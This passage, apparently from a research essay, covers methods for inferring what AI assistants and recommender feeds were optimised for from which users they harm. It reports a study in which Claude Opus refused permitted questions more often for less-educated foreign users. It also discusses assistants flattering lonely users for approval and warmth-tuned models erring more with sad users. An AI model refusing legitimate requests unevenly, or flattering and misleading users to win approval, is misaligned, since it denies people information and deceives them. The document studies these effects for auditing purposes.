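Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this training can make them withhold information from particular groups. Claude Opus refused 10.9% of questions when the user was described as less educated and foreign, 3.0% when the user was described as less educated and American, and 3.6% when there was no description. Many of the refusals concerned nuclear power, weapons, drugs or reproductive anatomy. Claude refused to tell a less educated Russian user which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, but answered the same question when the user was not described.

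Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may have discouraged the model from answering people it might misinform. Given the topics, sensitivity to danger is another possible explanation. Under either explanation, training caused the behaviour, but it is hard to see how optimisation for approval or time spent could have. A user who asks about ovulation and is invited to discuss fishing instead is unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

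Safety training can also leave one group at higher risk by protecting other groups more. Suppose an assistant initially gives harmful replies to 5% of messages from distressed users. Safety training reduces this to 1% for messages containing words that the developer associated with distress, but the rate stays at 5% for other messages. If 60% of distressed adults and 10% of distressed teenagers use those words, the overall rate falls to 2.6% for adults and 4.6% for teenagers.

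An auditor who tested only the finished assistant would find that it gave harmful replies to teenagers almost twice as often as to other users, and might suspect that the company had optimised it to exploit them. Testing the earlier version too would show that the rate for teenagers had fallen slightly, whereas optimising for an objective that rewarded harmful replies to teenagers should have raised it. However, if the company did safety training at the same time as this optimisation, the safety training may hide part of the rise.

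### Instructions from the company that deploys a model

Many companies build products on another developer's model by giving it written instructions. A shop might tell its assistant to promote an instalment plan to anyone who mentions money trouble. Customers short of money would then receive more harmful advice than others, even if nobody had trained the model to sell anything.

As the customer service tests by Jiang and colleagues showed, the instruction doesn't even have to mention vulnerable customers.

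Removing the instruction and repeating the same conversations would show how much of the difference it caused. Outsiders who can't see a company's instructions may be able to use the underlying model directly, or compare products from several companies that use it. If only one company's assistant pressures customers who are short of money, that company's instructions are a likely cause, though it may also have trained the model further.

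If a company tells its assistant to target people with debts, we know what the company wanted, even though training did not cause the behaviour. A lawsuit against the model's developer could therefore fail on the same evidence that would win a lawsuit against the company using the model.

### Matching explanations to tests

Several of these causes can operate together, as price and predicted response did in the experiments by Ali and colleagues, so evidence for one doesn't rule out optimisation for the stated objective. The investigator needs to know how much of the difference remains when that cause is absent or equal for both groups. The table shows where each rival explanation and optimisation predict different results. Its last column assumes that the objective rewards the harmful output more with the harmed group than with others.

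| Rival explanation | What we would expect to find | What optimisation for the stated objective predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Users look for the harmful material | The difference comes mainly from searches and accounts users found for themselves | The difference comes mainly from recommendations |
| The harm changed who counts as vulnerable | The difference disappears when researchers measure vulnerability beforehand | The difference remains |
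| Some people are cheaper to reach | A harmless ad with the same budget, timing and target audience has the same skew | The harmful ad reaches more of the people likely to click on it than the harmless one does |
| The model inherited the behaviour | The groups differed by the same log-odds before training for the objective | The gap in log-odds widens during that training |
| The model is less capable with one group | It makes more mistakes of every kind with that group | Its extra mistakes are mainly those that the group rewards |
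| Safety training affects groups unequally | Extra refusals concern sensitive topics, or harmful replies fall less for one group than for others | Harmful replies to the harmed group rise above their starting rate |
| A company gave the model instructions | The difference disappears without the instructions | The difference remains without them |
| One group uses the system more or is more susceptible | Each group receives harmful replies at the same rate per message | The harmed group receives them at a higher rate, if the system has a cue to recognise it |

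## Recovering the objective from who was affected

An investigator who has ruled out the rival explanations may still not know what the developer optimised the system for. Using the tilt to predict which users training should affect requires a candidate objective. An investigator who doesn't have one must work backwards, inferring which objectives would fit from who received the harmful outputs and how each group responded to them.

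Economists have tried to infer the objectives of government programmes from whom they prioritise. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) consider two reasons a policy might put some people ahead of others: the government may favour those people, or they may benefit more. Similarly, if an assistant flatters lonely users most, training may have given their approval extra weight, or flattery may win more approval from them.

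### One ranking, three sets of values

Björkegren and colleagues suppose that a government ranks households for a treatment, such as a cash grant, by how much treating each one adds to total welfare as the government implicitly counts it. For household i,

value of treating i = wᵢ × (b₁ × effect on outcome 1 + b₂ × effect on outcome 2 + … + a)

The welfare weight wᵢ depends on the household's characteristics and sets how much a gain to that household counts. Each b is the value of an outcome, such as health or consumption, and a is the value of giving the treatment regardless of its effects.

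Very different weights can fit the same ranking. Suppose only one outcome matters, a is zero, and a grant would improve a rich household's outcome by 10 points. The government gives the grant to a poor household instead. If the poor household would also gain 10 points, the government must give it more weight. If it would gain 20, equal weights are enough to explain the choice. If it would gain 40, the government could value its gains half as much as the rich household's and still put it first.

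To find out which case applies, the researchers first estimate how much each household would benefit, ideally from a randomised trial. They then look for the weights that best explain the ranking, given those benefits. They treat the ranking as if the government filled the places one at a time, with some random error. Writing V for the value of treating a household,

probability that i takes the next place = exp(Vᵢ) / sum of exp(V) over all households not yet placed

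If three households have values of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or 49%, while the reverse order has a probability of 2%. The likelihood of the whole ranking is the product of the probabilities for every place, and a computer searches for the weights that maximise it. The same method works when researchers know only who received the treatment, though less precisely.

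### Mexico's cash transfers

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a programme that began in 1997 and paid poor Mexican households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. The government used a poverty score to choose eligible households within poor villages. It introduced the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages out of 506 in 1998 and in the other 186 two years later, so the researchers could compare the two groups. On average, the money raised consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but hardly changed school attendance.

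The table shows how four characteristics affected a household's priority, and the weight implied for each after the researchers adjusted for differences in benefit. Both columns use a logarithmic scale, on which zero means no difference.

| Characteristic | Priority in the ranking | Implied welfare weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +0.61 | −0.17 |
| One more household member | +0.12 | +0.10 |
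| Income (per unit of log income) | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Head of household completed middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 |

Indigenous households gained much more consumption from the money than other households, so the first column alone doesn't show that the programme favoured them. If the government had given every household the same weight and valued the outcomes as estimated, indigenous households would have had an advantage of 1.99 in the ranking, over three times their actual advantage. The ranking therefore implies no extra weight on them, and perhaps slightly less weight than on other households. The other three characteristics kept most of their influence, so allowing for benefits doesn't automatically remove apparent favouritism.

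The sign of the indigenous weight depends on modelling choices. It becomes positive, though still small, if the researchers value consumption in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale, or if they use only eligibility instead of the full ranking. A 2022 draft, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, concluded that the programme gave indigenous households a weight 11.7% lower than other households'. The 2025 version claims only that the programme did not give them a higher weight, which the evidence supports better.

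The results also depend on which outcomes the researchers include. When they left out consumption, the weights were close to the raw ranking, because nothing else in the model could explain why indigenous households ranked so high. Likewise, an investigator who forgot to measure approval might attribute an assistant's flattery of lonely users to a special interest in lonely people.

### The exclusion restriction

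The method needs at least one characteristic that changes how much people benefit but doesn't directly change how much their benefits count. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Without it, the welfare weights could depend on everything that predicts benefits. The researchers could then set every b to zero and explain the whole ranking with the weights alone, so they could never establish from the data that benefits mattered.

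In the PROGRESA study, the excluded characteristics described a household's composition, such as how many women aged 20 to 34 lived there. These characteristics helped predict the effects of the money, but officials probably didn't value a child's welfare more because an aunt lived in the house. The researchers could therefore compare households with the same weight but different expected benefits. If households that would gain more consumption ranked higher, the policy placed a value on consumption.

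This reasoning fails if an excluded characteristic is a sign of something the government does care about. Björkegren and colleagues imagine officials who prioritise needy households. Neediness is hard to measure, but needier households tend to spend more of a grant on food. Someone using the method could then wrongly conclude that the officials valued all households equally and wanted to increase food consumption.

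Researchers who can't defend an exclusion can assume part of the objective and estimate the rest. They might weight every household equally and ask which values of the outcomes would fit the policy, or assume that only health matters and ask which households the policy favours. This can show that a proposed objective would require implausible weights, but not that the assumed part is true.

### When training chooses the outputs

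Applying the method to an AI system requires several changes. A government with a limited budget chooses between households, whereas an assistant chooses between possible replies to the same person and can flatter everybody. An assistant also has a base policy, so the investigator should try to explain the shift in behaviour during training instead of the final behaviour. Combining the welfare model with the log-odds rule gives, for group g,

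shift in log-odds = β × w_g × (b₁ × approval gap + b₂ × return gap + a)

Here w_g is the weight training gives to each point of reward from group g. For example, a company might count subscribers' ratings double. The term a covers any reward for the harmful kind of reply that is the same for everyone, such as the extra score a reward model gives to a confident tone.

A cash grant presumably exists to help people, but a company that trains for approval gains nothing from the damage that flattery does. The investigator can therefore add harm to the outcomes and estimate its value separately. If approval and return visits explain the shifts, the estimated value of harm should be close to zero, which would make the harm incidental. This only works if some replies please users without harming them and others harm them without pleasing them, because no data on behaviour can separate the two values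 if harm and approval always occur together.

The analysis should measure effects on the reward during training. A study after release may find that flattery now drives lonely users away, perhaps because they have grown tired of it. Using those later reactions to infer the objective would give the wrong values. Björkegren and colleagues face a similar problem, because officials may have had mistaken beliefs about whom a programme would help.

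Suppose a is zero and comparing the assistant before and after training gives the shifts below for the four groups used earlier to distinguish training on ratings from training on return visits. The last two columns show what β × w_g × b would have to be for each group if the objective included only approval or only return visits.

| Group | Approval gap | Return gap | Observed shift in log-odds | Needed if only approval counts | Needed if only return visits count |
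|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term planners | +1.2 | +0.3 | +1.35 | 1.13 | 4.5 |
| Same-day repairers | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.65 | 0.81 | −2.2 |
| Repeat askers | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.30 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Indifferent users | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any value | Any value |

A mixed objective that counts a point of approval twice as much as a return visit fits these shifts exactly, with equal weights for all groups. Approval alone also fits, if training weighted the planners' ratings about 50% more than the repeat askers'. Return visits alone would fit only if training rewarded some people's visits and penalised others'. Björkegren and colleagues exclude such negative weights by assumption, and a company is unlikely to want them. The investigator can therefore reject return visits as the only objective, but choosing between approval and the mixture requires an exclusion restriction.

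### What could be excluded for an assistant or a feed

For an assistant, the kind of request is a promising candidate. The same user may ask about a pension on Monday and a leaking tap on Tuesday. Agreeing with a bad plan will affect her ratings and return visits differently in the two cases, but the company has little reason to give her rating more weight on one day than on the other. Suppose that the gaps and shifts in the table came from the same people making both kinds of request. If the assistant were optimised for approval alone, the shift for long-term plans would be 1.5 times the shift for repairs, since the approval gaps are 1.2 and 0.8. The mixture predicts a ratio of 2.1, which is what the investigator observes. Because the weight is the same in both cases, a difference in weight can no longer explain how approval alone could produce that ratio.

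The comparison would be misleading if the company had also trained the assistant to be careful about money but not about plumbing. The kind of request would then affect the objective directly. An investigator could reduce this risk by comparing requests on one subject, such as savings plans that fail within a week and those that take years to fail.

For a video feed, the excluded characteristic might be how much time a person has. An hour-long conspiracy video can add far more viewing time on a free evening than on a ten-minute bus ride, while the chance of a click may be about the same. A feed optimised for viewing time should therefore recommend more of these videos in the evening, while one optimised for clicks should not. This inference fails if people are also in a different mood in the evening, unless the investigator measures how their clicks change.

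Age and loneliness are poorly suited to inferring the objective, although most complaints concern them. A company may value teenagers' time more because they could remain customers for decades, or it may restrict what they see to protect them. Either policy would put age directly into the objective, so the investigator needs other characteristics to find out why the system treats teenagers differently.

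*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) has a related result for agents that learn to maximise a reward under a penalty resembling the KL penalty. An agent's behaviour in a single environment leaves the reward ambiguous, but its behaviour for the same reward in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. For an assistant, this would mean training it on the same objective with users who react differently. Moving a finished assistant to a new country wouldn't be enough, because it would still behave as it had learned to with its original users.

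### Rewarding a level or a change

So far, the method has assumed that a policy chooses people according to how much the treatment changes their outcomes. Björkegren and colleagues point out that private organisations often care about the level of the outcome instead. An employer usually hires the candidate who will perform best, even if the job would improve another candidate's performance more.

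The distinction makes no difference when an assistant chooses between replies to one user. What she would have done without any reply is the same whichever reply it gives, so subtracting it from every reward changes nothing. It matters when a system chooses between people, as when an app decides who receives a limited number of notifications. Suppose that a gambling app can notify half of its users:

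| | Deposit money if notified | Deposit money if not notified | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular gamblers | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| People trying to stop | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

If the objective rewards any deposit after a notification, the app will notify regular gamblers, most of whom would have deposited anyway. If it rewards only deposits that the notification caused, the app will notify people who are trying to stop, and the notifications will do far more damage. Concentrated harm to that group would therefore suggest that the company rewarded changes in behaviour. Internal records of experiments that withheld notifications from some users would support this, since the effect of notifications is hard to estimate without such experiments.

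An investigator who assumes the wrong kind of objective can infer bizarre preferences. The app may have notified regular gamblers because its objective counted every deposit equally, including those they would have made anyway. An investigator who assumed that the objective counted only deposits caused by notifications would conclude that it weighted regular gamblers' deposits at least ten times as heavily as other people's.

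Real experiments show how different the two selections can be. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed text and email reminders for students at the City University of New York to renew their financial aid. In 2017, reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated how much of this gain the university would have achieved by reminding only half of the students:

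| Students reminded | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| A random half | Half |
| The half with the largest effects, as estimated by a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects, as estimated by the best model | About 75% |

The students who seemed to need reminders most were among those who benefited least. In the best model, a reminder shifts everyone's log-odds of applying by the same amount, as the tilt does for groups with equal reward gaps. Such a shift adds few percentage points to a very low probability, so reminders did most for students who were already fairly likely to apply.

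Not all other programmes follow this pattern. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) re-analysed five randomised trials. These tested grants to very poor families, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. People at higher risk of a bad outcome often did benefit more, so choosing them usually beat choosing at random. But choosing people by their estimated benefit did better still, often producing at least three times the average effect.

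Sharma and Wilder also asked how strongly a policymaker would have to favour high-risk people to prefer selecting people by risk. In most of their comparisons, someone at the 75th percentile of risk would have to count more than seven times as much as someone at the 25th. An economist who saw an agency select high-risk people, and assumed it was maximising benefits, might infer a preference that strong. A more ordinary explanation is that the agency had records to predict risk but had never run a trial to measure benefits.

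An objective can also depend on both how poor people would be without help and how much they would gain from it. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, studied cash transfers in Kenya. The half of households predicted to be poorest without help consumed 45% less per person than the half predicted to benefit most, but the effect on consumption was 64% larger in the latter group. A government that valued an extra shilling more when it went to a poorer household would have to weigh the first group's greater poverty against the second group's larger gains. If a researcher wrongly assumed that the government valued every shilling equally, its concern about low consumption would look like favouritism towards the kinds of people who happen to be poor.

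### Outcome tests and marginal cases

An older way to infer a decision-maker's preferences is to look at how often its decisions succeed. The economist Gary Becker proposed this outcome test for discrimination, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular methods. If a bank's minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers do, the bank may be requiring minority applicants to be more reliable. The test is attractive because researchers don't need to know everything the bank knew about each applicant.

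Its flaw is that a group's average success rate can differ from the success rate of the applicants whom the bank only just accepted. Suppose that a bank accepts everyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying:

| | Accepted applicants with a 95% chance of repaying | Accepted applicants with a 75% chance | Average repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 91% |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 79% |

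The outcome test would suggest that the bank holds group A to a higher standard, although it uses the same threshold for both. The test can also miss real discrimination. Suppose instead that half of group A's applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have a 75% chance, while group B's are split evenly between 85% and 75%. If the bank accepts everyone in group A but rejects the weaker half of group B, the accepted applicants in both groups will repay 85% of the time.

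Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) examines 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and finds that the problem can make outcome tests misleading in practice as well as in theory. In this setting, a search that finds something illegal is the equivalent of a repaid loan. The paper's alternative, the threshold test, jointly estimates each group's distribution of risk and the level of risk at which police search its members. The test relies on a statistical model of the risks, because nobody learns what unsearched drivers were carrying.

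An auditor could make the same mistake with an assistant. Suppose the table shows thumbs-up ratings instead of repayments, with lonely users as group B. The assistant's only objective is approval, and it agrees with a plan from either group whenever it expects at least a 70% chance of a thumbs-up. When it agrees, lonely users give a thumbs-up 79% of the time and other users 91%, so the auditor might wrongly conclude that some other objective makes it agree with lonely people.

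The auditor should compare borderline cases, which are easier to identify here than in studies of the police because the auditor can use the model to calculate how likely it was to agree with each message. The borderline messages are those where it was about as likely to correct the user as to agree. An even better test compares lonely users with other users whose messages have the same approval gap. If training shifted the log-odds of agreement further for the lonely users, then either their approval counted for more or the objective included something besides approval.

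### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the general problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the set of rewards for which a given behaviour would be the best possible. This set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since every behaviour is then equally good, and it usually includes many less trivial rewards.

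A change to a reward that leaves the resulting behaviour the same could not be detected even with infinite data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes do this, including changes of scale. If a company doubled every reward and halved β, the tilted policy would stay the same, so we can recover at most the product of β and the reward from behaviour.

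Another is potential shaping, which moves reward from one point in a sequence to another. Suppose that one company rewards its assistant for the user's mood at the end of a conversation, and another rewards its assistant for the improvement in mood after each message. The improvements add up to the final mood minus the initial mood, and the assistant can't change the initial mood. Both rewards therefore favour the same conversations, and no collection of transcripts could show which company used which reward.

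Skalse and colleagues emphasise that ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining rewards lead to the same answer to the question at hand. Someone who wants to know whether either company trained for good moods doesn't need to distinguish these two rewards. But suppose approval gaps and return gaps are proportional in every group an investigator has studied, so that either objective correctly predicts which of those groups the assistant flatters most. A court asking whether the company trained for return visits and a regulator predicting how the same training would affect a new group for whom the gaps differ would both need to know which objective was responsible.

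These results assume that the system is good at maximising its reward, or falls short of it in a known way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, and show that any reward can explain any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. For an assistant that encourages gambling, training takes the place of the planner, and the explanations include:

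- a reward for encouraging gambling, with training that works;
- a penalty for encouraging gambling, with training that does the opposite of what the reward asks;
- no reward for anything, with training that produces this behaviour regardless.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The second explanation differs from the first by little more than two minus signs, so it is about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that degenerate explanations like the third tend to be simpler than a realistic account of an agent's goals and mistakes. Observing the agent in more environments may not help either, because a strange enough planner can also account for its behaviour there. We therefore need some assumption about how the agent makes mistakes that doesn't come from its behaviour or from a preference for simplicity.

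For humans, that assumption may be little more than a shared judgement about what counts as irrational. With AI systems, people can test it by studying training separately from the system under suspicion. The experiments on reward models and robots, for example, showed that optimisation usually moves behaviour in the direction the reward predicts. Training that reliably does the opposite is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a programmer could cause it by getting a sign wrong.

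More ordinary errors are harder to rule out. A company may ask its raters to reward good advice, but the raters may give higher scores to advice that sounds confident. The assistant's behaviour would then reflect the scores, and an investigator who recovered them perfectly would still not know what the company had asked for. Training may also stop early or carry a behaviour from one group to another, and the ranking model would treat either as random error even though it could affect some groups more than others. Investigators could test how much these errors matter by training several small models on objectives they choose, then showing colleagues who don't know the objectives only the resulting behaviour and the users' reactions. If the colleagues often named the wrong objective, their method would be too unreliable to use against a company.

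## Changing the objective and seeing whether the pattern moves

Inferring a system's objective from its behaviour is much less ambiguous if someone can change the objective. The argument from concentrated harm assumes that the harm would not have fallen on the same people if the developer had optimised the system for something else. If it would have, the objective doesn't explain who suffered. A developer can test this by training a second version for a different objective and comparing how the two versions treat each group.

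### Comparing two versions and two groups

Suppose the developer trains the same base model twice, with the same prompts, the same amount of training and the same safety examples, but with different rewards. Call the suspected objective A and the comparison objective B. The estimate is a difference in differences:

(harmful rate under A − harmful rate under B, in the predicted group) − (harmful rate under A − harmful rate under B, among everyone else)

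For example, an auditor predicts that training on users' approval will make an assistant give more bad advice to distressed users. As a comparison, the developer trains another version on experts' ratings of the advice. The rates of harmful replies are:

| | Trained on users' approval | Trained on experts' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed users | 22% | 9% | 13 points |
| Other users | 5% | 3% | 2 points |

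The estimate is 13 − 2, or 11 points. An audit of the first version alone would have found a gap of 17 points between the groups, but 6 of those points also appear in the second version. The two versions share the original training text and the safety examples, and those 6 points could come from either.

With 1,000 replies in each of the four cells, the standard error is about 1.8 points. This doesn't include variation between training runs, and two runs with the same objective can produce somewhat different models. If the gap between the groups typically varies by 10 points from run to run, one run for each objective isn't enough to distinguish an estimate of 11 points from chance. The developer should repeat each run several times.

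A comparison version that behaves better in general can also mislead the auditor. If objective A gives rates of harmful behaviour of 20% and 10% in two groups, and objective B halves both, the gap between the groups falls from 10 points to 5. The estimate is then 5 points, even though both rates changed by the same proportion. In log-odds the estimate is only 0.06, so the auditor should report it on both scales.

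### Choosing the comparison objective

If both objectives reward the harmful reply with the same users, switching between them may not move the pattern, even if the first objective caused it. The log-odds rule shows what to look for. When the two versions have the same tilt strength β,

expected estimate in log-odds = β × [(gap under A − gap under B) in the predicted group − (gap under A − gap under B) among everyone else]

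In the earlier example of approval and return visits, the same-day repairers had an approval gap of +0.8 and a return gap of −0.3. The repeat askers had gaps of −0.4 and +0.2. At β = 1, replacing return visits with approval should raise the log-odds of agreement by 1.1 for the repairers and lower them by 0.6 for the askers. A reversal like this is better evidence than a shrinking gap, because a general improvement in the assistant would not produce it.

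### Increasing the strength of optimisation

A developer can also keep the objective and change β, which sets how strongly training optimises for it. If approval caused the difference between two groups, that difference should grow with β. The difference in log-odds should double when β doubles, if rewards are roughly constant within each kind of reply.

The percentage-point difference between two groups' rates can shrink again as β rises. Suppose both groups start with harmful replies to 2% of messages, and their reward gaps are +2 and +1. The difference is 8 points at β = 1 and 60 points at β = 3, but only 11 points at β = 6, when both rates are close to their maximum.

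People's reactions may not grow steadily either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users, for example by simulating emotion and disclosing things about itself. They added a "steering vector", a learned pattern of numbers, to the internal activations of a Llama model. In a calibration study with 297 people, the behaviour increased in line with the vector's strength.

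The researchers then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Their attachment to the chatbot, and how engaging and likeable they found it, peaked at moderate strength. An investigator who increased the strength and measured only attachment might see attachment fall and wrongly conclude that the behaviour had weakened. A graded test should therefore measure the chatbot's replies as well as their effects on people.

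Kirk and colleagues varied the behaviour directly, without optimising for anything users did. If approval peaks at moderate warmth, stronger optimisation for approval should make moderately warm replies more common instead of making the chatbot ever warmer. So the investigator needs to know which replies get the most reward before predicting what a larger β will do.

### Training models to be warm or cold

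The closest laboratory example of a switch between objectives involves conversational style. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbots' replies in 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations, making them warmer while keeping their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies, then tested the original and warm models on factual and medical questions with known answers, sometimes adding a sentence about the user's feelings or situation.

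The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when users expressed sadness, a difference in differences of 5.1 points. Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, and it narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

Those figures compare each warm model with its original. To check whether any further training would have raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. This is good evidence that warmth caused the additional errors. A general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, because the warm models did about as well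 as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

Nobody rewarded these models for misleading sad people. Since the rewritten replies were supposed to keep the same content, the extra errors were probably a side effect of learning the style. So changing the objective can show that training concentrated harm on a group without showing that the harm served the objective. To show that, the researchers would also need evidence that wrong answers to sad users scored higher for warmth than correct ones.

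The result also does not show what the models represent. A warm model might have an internal category for unhappy people, or it might respond to words that often precede comforting replies. Similarly, changing the objective in the favourite-colour experiment could have removed the harm without showing whether the model had any concept of gullibility.

As with the Roman and Greek transplant patients, a difference in effect between groups of users doesn't show that the trait defining the groups caused it. To show that the trait was the cause, a researcher has to consider what would happen if the trait itself changed, according to *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (2017). Ibrahim and colleagues could do this for expressions of sadness because they added these expressions to otherwise identical questions.

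### Random posts on an Indian platform

Experiments on live platforms reach real users but seldom change only the objective. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2024) reports an experiment on a TikTok-like platform in India with nearly 200 million users. The platform normally personalises each feed to maximise engagement. From February 2023 until the end of the year, it instead showed randomly selected posts to about a million randomly chosen users, 0.5% of the total. About 4 million others formed a control group. Kalra analysed 231,814 active users of the Hindi version.

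Kalra used Google software to identify "toxic" posts, focusing on those attacking India's Muslim minority. In the first month, the random feed reduced the number of toxic posts people viewed by 27%, the number they shared by 20%, and the time they spent on the platform by 35%.

Toxic posts became a smaller share of the feed for the three-fifths of users whose feeds had been most toxic, and a larger share for the other two-fifths. Random selection would produce this pattern whatever the original objective was. If 5% of all posts are toxic, someone whose feed was 15% toxic will see fewer toxic posts, and someone whose feed was 1% toxic will see more. So although we would expect this pattern if optimising for engagement had concentrated toxic posts on certain people, the pattern alone doesn't show that it did.

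The random feed took away the platform's incentive to select engaging posts, but it also took away its ability to match posts to people. A feed that gave people exactly what they asked for would also have lost its pattern. Separating the incentive from the ability requires four kinds of feed:

| | Uses information about each user | Ignores that information |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for engagement | Posts this user is likely to engage with | Posts the average user is likely to engage with |
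| Optimised for stated preferences | Posts this user says they want | Posts the average user says they want |

The two feeds in the first column are both personalised but have different objectives, so comparing them would show the effect of changing the objective. Comparing the two feeds in the first row would show how much of the concentration depends on personalisation.

Users also reacted to the random feed by sharing the toxic posts they saw at a rate 18% higher on average, an increase driven by people whose feeds had been the most toxic beforehand. Kalra concludes that sharing depends largely on tastes that people already had. Someone who likes to forward two such posts a week might do so whether the feed contains ten or twenty. This supports part of the demand explanation, and a count of shares would therefore understate how much the feed had changed. In a later survey, the most affected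 users also reported spending more time on other platforms, so their total exposure to toxic posts may have fallen by less than the drop measured on the platform.

### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, later published in PNAS Nexus) is an audit of Twitter that compared two personalised rankings with different objectives. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order.

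The engagement ranking chose tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more political hostility (by 0.24) than the most recent tweets. Its tweets also made readers feel worse about their political opponents (by 0.17). Users valued its tweets slightly more overall, but valued its political tweets less.

Milli and colleagues then built a third ranking from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had seen. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement ranking's. Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own political side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

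The engagement ranking showed readers more attacks on their own side than they said they wanted, so changing the objective changed how many of these attacks they saw. But readers' stated preferences favoured attacks on the other side about as much as the engagement ranking did, so the comparison gives no reason to blame engagement in particular for those.

The third ranking was exploratory and used a small pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected. The results also depended on how the comparison objective handled ties. Many tweets had equal scores, and when the researchers broke ties in favour of the less hostile tweet, the ranking contained much less hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side.

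The audit measured what the ranking showed to people across the political spectrum, but not whether it harmed a vulnerable group most. Researchers could test for that by defining groups beforehand, such as people with and without a history of eating disorders, and comparing how much the two rankings differ in the harmful posts they select for each group.

### Side effects of a new ranking

A new objective usually changes more than the behaviour an investigator cares about. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension altered desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, while a randomly assigned control group kept the platforms' own rankings. Some of the alternatives promoted posts likely to bridge political divides, and one added news from credible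 sources.

Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They also made people's reported experiences of social media worse by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the ranking that added news and another that challenged political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these two rankings may have displaced posts that users found valuable. If an investigator had been measuring distress, such a loss could have hidden a benefit from the new objective.

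One defence is to try several comparison objectives with different side effects. If harm to the predicted group decreases under all of them, the original objective is a more likely cause than any one side effect.

The experiment also helps check whether the platforms were maximising time spent, because replacing a ranking that does so should reduce that time. The alternative rankings reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. X may therefore not have been maximising time on desktop computers, or may have been doing so badly. Any explanation that attributes a pattern of harm on X to maximising time spent would have to account for this increase.

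The extension could only work with the top 30 to 50 posts in each platform's own feed, plus any that it added, so the original rankings still influenced what people saw. If a pattern of harm had persisted, that would have been only weak evidence that the original objective was not responsible.

### Users who have already adapted

Removing an objective may not undo what it caused. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect.

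The accounts that people follow help explain the asymmetry. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. People kept following these accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so the accounts' posts still appeared in their feeds.

A researcher who had only switched the algorithm off might have concluded that it didn't affect opinions. Similarly, a teenager who followed extreme diet accounts because a feed recommended them may keep seeing their posts after the company changes the objective. Researchers can reduce this problem by studying new users or by switching the objective in both directions. With a chatbot, they can also send the same messages to each version, which removes the influence of what users have learned.

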